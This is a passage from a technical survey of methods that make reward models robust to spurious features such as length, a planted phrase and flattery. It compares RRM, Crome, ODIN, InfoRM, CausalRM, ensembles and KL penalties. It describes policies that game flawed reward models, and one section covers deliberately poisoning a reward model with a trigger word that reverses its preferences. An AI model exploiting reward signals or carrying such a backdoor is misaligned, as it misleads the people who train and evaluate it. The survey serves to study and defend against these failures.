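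They also planted an artefact of their own, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", in one in ten winning answers in the training data, and then in some of the candidate answers in a best-of-n test. The ordinary reward model chose answers with the phrase more often than the RRM model did. This is good evidence for the method because the phrase was certainly spurious.

The assumption behind RRM doesn't fit every spurious feature. Agreement with the user's opinion depends on the prompt, so swapping answers won't expose it. Some real qualities, such as correct arithmetic, are partly visible without the prompt, and the ties teach the model to ignore them when an answer is off topic. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code, but that would better explain why accuracy didn't improve than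 why it fell.

### Rewriting one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a method called Crome to make more specific pairs. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists five attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and Crome labels the better version as preferred. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. It trains on the sum of the usual Bradley-Terry loss and the tie loss given earlier, weighted equally. The ties are meant to weaken the influence of spurious attributes, although *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts Crome, as a method that strengthens the influence of causal attributes,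 with RRM, which weakens that of spurious ones.

Rewriting an answer often changes more than the developer asked for, as it did when Reber and colleagues used rewrites to measure bias. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and training on the new pair would then teach the reward model to favor length. Srivastava and colleagues address this by reusing the pair under an unrelated question. The longer, clearer answer is preferred under its own question, but the two answers tie under the unrelated one, so the model should learn not to reward length alone.

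This works only if the model treats length the same way in both situations. Suppose it learns

score = relevance × (quality + b × length),

where relevance is zero for an unrelated question. Every tie then fits exactly, whatever the value of b. RRM's swapped pairs fit as well, provided that every relevant answer scores above zero. A model with enough capacity to multiply relevance by length could therefore keep a length bonus for relevant answers. The much shorter answers chosen with RRM suggest that training did not simply produce this solution, but the constructed pairs don't rule it out.

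Srivastava and colleagues tested a version with ties between relevant answers. They rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style, then labeled the two a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, which makes superficial changes to the input, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The rewritten content didn't always match, so some of the ties were probably wrong. Every version with ties did better than training on the causal rewrites alone.

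Crome's results also depend on which language model writes the new answers. With the weaker Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2. The definition of quality also comes from the language model, so if that definition includes a confident tone, Crome will strengthen the reward for confidence.

For Bradley-Terry reward models with 9 billion parameters, Srivastava and colleagues report these accuracies:

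| Training | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome is slightly worse on ordinary held-out pairs, so a developer selecting models by that measure would reject the most robust one. RRM raised accuracy on reasoning questions in these runs, which suggests that the drop in the original study was specific to its dataset or training.

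The benefits under optimisation are smaller. Srivastava and colleagues had reward models choose among candidate answers to harmful requests. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the share of chosen answers that complied rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and more slowly, from 32.2% to 39.4%, with Crome. In general use, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice about twice as often as the ordinary model's, with both 4 and 32 candidates. The reward models only selected among existing answers, so these results don't show how a policy trained on Crome's scores would behave.

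### Knowledge, cost and model size

The methods differ most in what the designer has to know beforehand:

| Method | What it requires | Main cost | Strongest optimisation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh comparisons | A policy that produces informative behaviour | New labels in every round | Reinforcement learning, which still failed |
| IMPEC | Recordings in which the features sometimes conflict, and consistent answers | A person available during training | Reinforcement learning on small grids |
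| ReCouPLe | Correct reasons, ideally shared by tasks with different correlations | A reason for some or all pairs | Offline reinforcement learning |
| RRM | Spurious features that don't depend on the prompt | Training on about 3.5 times as much data | Best of 64, and direct preference optimisation |
| Crome | A language model that can identify and edit real quality | About ten rewrites per original answer, and 3.5 times as much training data | Best of 32 |

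None of these remedies needs a list of spurious features, which is their advantage over deleting inputs. RRM is probably the easiest to adopt for text because it needs neither new labels nor rewriting. For robots, its swaps would often be too easy to spot, since a trajectory from an unrelated task may look nothing like the one required.

Tien and colleagues varied the size of their reward models, but not in the test with fresh comparisons. Among these studies, only Srivastava and colleagues tried a remedy on reward models of several sizes. They trained Bradley-Terry models on three base models and measured average accuracy on RewardBench:

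| Base model | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome's gains over training on the original pairs were 6.9, 8.1 and 6.3 points, with no trend by model size. For reward models that read both answers together and pick one, the gains were 16.9, 5.0 and 6.6 points. The smallest of these models gained the most, but it started at 53.8%, so it had much more room to improve.

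These figures show that constructed pairs can help at each size, but they are a poor test of whether larger models need them more. The two smaller models were each trained only once, and the three models differ in more than size. RewardBench accuracy can also rise because a model judges quality better, not only because it relies less on spurious features. A more direct test would train models of several sizes from one family on the same pairs and measure how much a known artefact, such as Liu and colleagues' planted phrase, changes the scores each model gives.

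## Remedies in training: the reward model and the policy

A developer who can't collect better comparisons can still change how the reward model learns from the existing ones, or limit how far a policy can exploit the reward model's scores. Some of these methods work only if the developer can identify the spurious feature, while others try to work without that knowledge.

### Penalising a feature the developer can name

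*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) targets length in language reward models. Its reward model computes two outputs from the same internal representation, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Training fits their sum to the preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and adds a second loss,

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where L is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer and ρ is the correlation across a batch. This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score follows length perfectly. The policy then trains on r_Q alone.

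Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relationship, so a quality score that peaks at medium length could still pass. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter penalty. It sorts answers into bins by length and adds to the usual loss

λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where P_m is the distribution, within bin m, of the learned representation that determines the score. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ, and the sum covers all pairs of bins. The same penalty works for a yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer contains a stock phrase.

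Like the literal form of causal invariance, both penalties are too strict if better answers really do tend to be longer. Suppose quality q and length L are both standardised and have a correlation of 0.5, and that people's choices depend only on q. *ODIN*'s losses are then lowest with

r_Q = q − 0.5L and r_L = 0.5L.

The sum is q, so it fits the labels as well as possible, and the second loss is −1. But removing the correlation between r_Q and length has created a causal effect, because r_Q now penalises length. An answer that gets one standard deviation longer without getting better loses half a point. If q and L are jointly normal, this r_Q is also independent of L, so it would pass the MMD penalty too.

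Even so, *ODIN* led to better policies than an ordinary reward model did. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the study compared policies at equal average length. *ODIN*'s policies won more often with both reinforcement learning algorithms tested. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each token during policy training also helped, but less.

### Compressing and splitting the representation

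Other methods don't need a named feature. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, limit how much information about an answer can reach the score. If X is the answer, S the reward model's internal representation and Y the preference label, the aim is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards information that predicts the label, and the second penalises the rest. Neither term is easy to compute, so training uses a substitute. The network turns each answer into a set of normal distributions, and the loss adds a penalty for how far each one is from the standard normal. With mean μ and standard deviation s, the penalty is

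½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²),

which is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1 for every answer, so that the distribution reveals nothing about which answer it came from. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) keeps the same objective.

Miao and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, policies trained on ordinary scores eventually got worse, as scored by the gold model, while policies trained with InfoRM kept improving, even when the researchers deliberately reversed 25% of the labels.

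CausalRM, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, extends InfoRM by splitting the representation into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512. Only the causal part feeds the reward. With the weights from the main experiments, the loss is

L_pref + 0.001·KL_c + 0.001·KL_nc + 0.001·L_rec − 0.05·L_adv.

- L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, computed from the causal part.
- KL_c and KL_nc are InfoRM's information penalty, applied to each part.
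- L_rec is the error in reconstructing the original representation from both parts together. It discourages the network from simply discarding information.
- L_adv is the loss of an extra predictor that tries to guess the preferred answer from the non-causal part. The predictor minimises this loss while the rest of the network maximises it, which should remove information about preferences from the non-causal part.

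Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on mathematical solutions and on dialogue. For a second dialogue test, they used the planted phrase from the RRM study, adding it to 80% of the winning training answers and 20% of the losing ones. They also added it to some test answers regardless of quality. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly, first on data from the training source and then on other datasets. ODIN and the MMD penalty targeted length in the first test and the phrase in the second.

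| Reward model | Developer names the feature? | Mathematics | Dialogue with the planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 67.9 / 83.0 | 59.2 / 53.9 |
| ODIN | Yes | 68.8 / 83.2 | 66.7 / 57.5 |
| MMD penalty | Yes | 69.3 / 83.6 | 67.1 / 57.9 |
| InfoRM | No | 66.1 / 82.5 | 66.8 / 57.3 |
| CausalRM | No | 70.1 / 85.6 | 70.6 / 61.2 |

The planted phrase is a demanding test because picking the answer that contains it, and guessing when both or neither do, would be right on 80% of the training pairs. None of these models did that well on ordinary dialogue. CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy on data from the training source compared with its unmodified version, while the ordinary model lost 11.4. Oddly, knowing the phrase in advance gave ODIN and the MMD penalty almost no advantage over InfoRM.

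In another test, Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer of a solution from right to wrong. The score fell in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM, 65.0% with the ordinary model and 29.1% with InfoRM. CausalRM's average score also varied least with solution length. Its standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. The length comparison is weaker evidence because the groups contain different problems. Harder problems need longer solutions, and a score that is lower for every solution to a hard problem does no harm.

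Policies trained on CausalRM's scores solved 74.0% of problems from the training source, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning. However, GoalRM, which trains the representation to separate preferred from rejected answers but does not split it, reached 72.5%.

InfoRM's policy collapsed to 48.0% as it increasingly produced unfinished solutions without the boxed final answer that the marking program looks for. This may be partly due to the settings. Yang and colleagues used the recommended information penalty of 0.1 for InfoRM, a hundred times the value they chose for CausalRM, and CausalRM itself became less accurate when its penalty on the causal part reached 0.01. In their tests, CausalRM without the split representation scored exactly the same as InfoRM, so the two were probably the same model. If so, the four points they attribute to splitting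 the representation could come partly from the weaker penalty.

### How the model could know which part is causal

CausalRM's loss separates information that predicts preferences from information that doesn't, and no term in it refers to causes. A spurious feature predicts preferences by definition. If length helps to predict the labels, the extra predictor can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction term then favors keeping it in the causal part.

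In the earlier example with two features, if z equals x in every training state, swapping their places leaves every term of the loss unchanged, so the network could just as well put z in the causal part. InfoRM has the same problem, and its penalty may even favour the wrong feature. A proof's length is easier to detect than its correctness, so length may predict more of the label for the same information penalty. The penalty can still remove detail that has little to do with the labels, including detail a large network would use to memorise mistakes.

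Yang and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the causal part under conditions that supply the information missing from preference data alone. The data must come from several environments in which the spurious features behave differently, and the learned causal part must have the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM trains on one dataset at a time, and no term in its loss compares environments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causes from preference data alone is still an open problem in general.

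*ODIN* cites a proof that unsupervised learning can't separate factors such as length without built-in assumptions about the models and data, so it measures length directly. In CausalRM, those assumptions must come from the pretrained language model, the sizes of the two parts and the penalties. They evidently worked for the planted phrase, though the theory doesn't explain why. The penalties seem to matter a great deal, since accuracy on mathematics fell to 60.4% without either information penalty, below the ordinary model's 67.9%.

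### Training several reward models

An ensemble takes a different approach. It assumes that separately trained reward models will make different mistakes, so disagreement between them is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five at a time and combined their scores R₁ to R₅ in three ways:

- the average, R̄;
- the worst case, min Rᵢ;
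- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, R̄ − λ · (1/5) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)².

Here is what each would do with three invented answers, using λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor, overrated by one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Poor, overrated by all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

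Averaging prefers the second answer to the good one, and the two conservative rules don't. None of them rejects the third.

Models trained on the same data are likely to share a spurious feature. In the linear example where z equals x, gradient descent from zero always gives both features a weight of 0.5, so five such models would agree on a score of 50 for the worthless state (x = 0, z = 100). Random starting points help only if they change the weights enough. Suppose the five weights on z are 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, and the weights on x make up the rest. Every model scores the good behaviour (x = z = 3) at 3. The worst-case score for a worthless state, the lowest of the five, is 0.03z, which exceeds 3 once z passes 100. The variance-penalised score is 0.05z − 0.0001z², because the variance grows with the square of z. This score peaks at 6.25 when z is 250, so the penalty stops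 the policy from increasing z without limit but still leaves it in a worthless state.

In Coste and colleagues' ensembles, all five models started from the same pretrained network and used the same labels. They differed only in the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, of which the team reversed 25% in the main tests. The following figures show how often the gold model preferred the ensemble's result to a single reward model's, so 50% means no improvement:

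| Size of each reward model | Best of 12,500, average | Best of 12,500, variance-penalised | Reinforcement learning, variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The benefit of using an ensemble did not shrink as the reward models grew, so it provides something that size alone doesn't. For best-of-n, most of the benefit came from plain averaging, which suggests that each model's errors were largely its own. The conservative rules mattered more in reinforcement learning, where averaging won only 50.8% of the time with the smallest models and 56.2% with the largest. In best-of-n, the conservative rules also prevented overoptimisation entirely, while averaging did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined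 with a small penalty on the policy's drift.

These tests don't show how the ensembles handle a known spurious feature. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) looked at that more directly and found several kinds of reward hacking that survived because every ensemble member made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. But separate pretraining is expensive, and most developers would start from one existing model.

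Designs that need fewer computing resources share even more of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one with a single network and several linear output layers, and another that gives each member its own small set of trainable adjustments. The second was more effective against reward hacking in the comparison the paper cites. This fits the same explanation, since members that share their internal features have fewer ways to disagree.

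### Keeping the policy near familiar behaviour

A flawed reward model does less damage if the policy stays close to the data used to train the reward model. Tien and colleagues tried to enforce this in their robot tasks by using a discriminator, like the one they had used to measure drift, to estimate how far the policy had moved from that data. They multiplied the estimate by λ and subtracted the result from the learned reward, testing λ at 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. No setting reduced reward misidentification, and performance got even worse with the penalty.

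The discriminator was fixed before policy training began, so the policy had a second learned function to exploit. Suppose an unfamiliar movement makes the discriminator output log-odds of −5, meaning that the state looks very much like training data. With λ = 10, the penalty is −50, so subtracting it adds 50 to the reward. Tien and colleagues give a similar explanation but still expect that other penalties of this kind could work.

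For language models, the usual penalty doesn't need a discriminator. The policy's reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the model it started from. Both models assign a probability to every answer, so a program can calculate the ratio exactly and update it as the policy changes. The starting point is also better. A language model that stays close to π₀ still writes sensible answers, whereas a robot that stays close to Tien and colleagues' data keeps making many random movements.

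If training finds the best policy for this objective, each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose a worthless answer scores 5 and a good one scores 3, but the starting model produces the worthless answer a million times less often than the good one. With β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of worthless to good answers by e², or about 7, so worthless answers stay extremely rare. With β = 0.2, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy produces one worthless answer for every 45 good ones. With β = 0.1, worthless answers outnumber good ones by almost 500 to 1.

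The penalty therefore works best against behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, and much less well against lists, flattery or extra length, which are already common. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, even β = 1 would leave the worthless one about seven times as common as the other.

A stronger penalty also prevents real improvement. *ODIN* reports that raising the penalty weight β stopped answers from growing too long but lowered their win rate. Coste and colleagues found that a policy trained on a single reward model needed β = 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, which considerably reduced performance. With a conservative ensemble, β = 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance.

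Other restraints on the policy have had modest or uneven effects. In *ODIN*'s experiments, smaller policy updates improved results at a given length by about 2.5 points on a scale where 50 means equal to the starting model. Capping the reward helped at some settings, but a cap set too low kept the policy from learning. Reusing answers from older versions of the policy should have made hacking less likely, but it made answers longer.

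### Finding and repairing features after training

Developers often use a reward model that someone else trained. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to repair such a model without retraining it, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network that represents another network's internal state as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

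The first step is to find changes that reverse the reward model's preference without changing which answer people would prefer. The study makes these changes in three ways:

- It finds the words that affect the score most and has GPT-4o replace them with others of the same meaning, repeating this until the preference reverses.
- It adds a warning to the better answer and a reassuring phrase to the worse one.
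- It inserts a trigger word into the prompt, after someone has deliberately poisoned the reward model's training data so that the word reverses its preferences.

A feature counts as unstable if the difference in its activity between the two answers changes a lot, on average, when the text changes in one of these ways. A small classifier that reads these differences can detect reversed preferences, and it works much better with the autoencoder's features than with the raw internal state. But the classifier needs both answers, and a reward model scores one at a time. For repair, the study therefore ranks features by how much their average activity rises in the altered texts, then cancels or reverses the ones that rise most. A second version trains a small network to correct the score using all the features, because the right adjustment can differ between answers.

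Both versions made far fewer wrong choices on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy, with little loss on unaltered text. But the method finds only the features that its chosen alterations activate, so a developer who never thinks to alter flattery or formatting may miss the features responsible for them. The alterations must also preserve human preferences, and it is doubtful that the warnings do. One example takes a correct answer about the Declaration of Independence and adds a notice that the response may be harmful or misleading. A reader could reasonably mark the answer down for that.

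Miao and colleagues look for overoptimisation while the policy is training. They noticed that when a policy overoptimised, many of its answers became outliers in InfoRM's compressed representation, far from the starting model's answers. Their *Cluster Separation Index* measures this shift, so a developer can stop training when the index rises sharply and doesn't need a gold model to decide when. They didn't see the same pattern in reward models without the information penalty. Like Tien and colleagues' estimates of drift, the index is limited because unfamiliar answers may be harmless.

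### Choosing capacity and regularisation

Developers usually choose the settings for all these methods by accuracy on held-out pairs, which predicted policy performance poorly in the robot experiments.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on language models, InfoRM ranked 82.5% of pairs correctly on mathematics problems from other datasets and the ordinary reward model ranked 83.0% correctly, but the policies trained on them solved 49.9% and 83.1% of those problems. Coste and colleagues trained one set of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise in best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that equal validation loss means equal robustness, but they compared proxies of different sizes, so the trend may not hold for individual models.

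Larger reward models have generally done better in language experiments with plenty of data. For example, CausalRM averaged 74.5% accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems with 1.5 billion parameters, 81.1% with 7 billion and 83.1% with 72 billion. Yang and colleagues did not report ordinary reward models at the smallest and largest sizes, so these figures don't show whether the method matters more or less as models grow. For small datasets like those in the robot study, a smaller network is safer.

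Weight penalties helped Sagawa and colleagues' image classifiers but harmed Bombari and Mondelli's linear models, so there is no general rule for regularisation. Their effect seems to depend on whether they mainly prevent memorisation or mainly favour whichever feature is easiest to use.

Held-out accuracy is still useful for rejecting reward models that haven't learned the task. To choose among the rest, a developer can edit one feature at a time and check that the score responds correctly, as Yang and colleagues did with final answers. The developer can also train a policy briefly on each candidate and have people compare some of the outputs, which takes more work but tests the reward model on the policy distribution.
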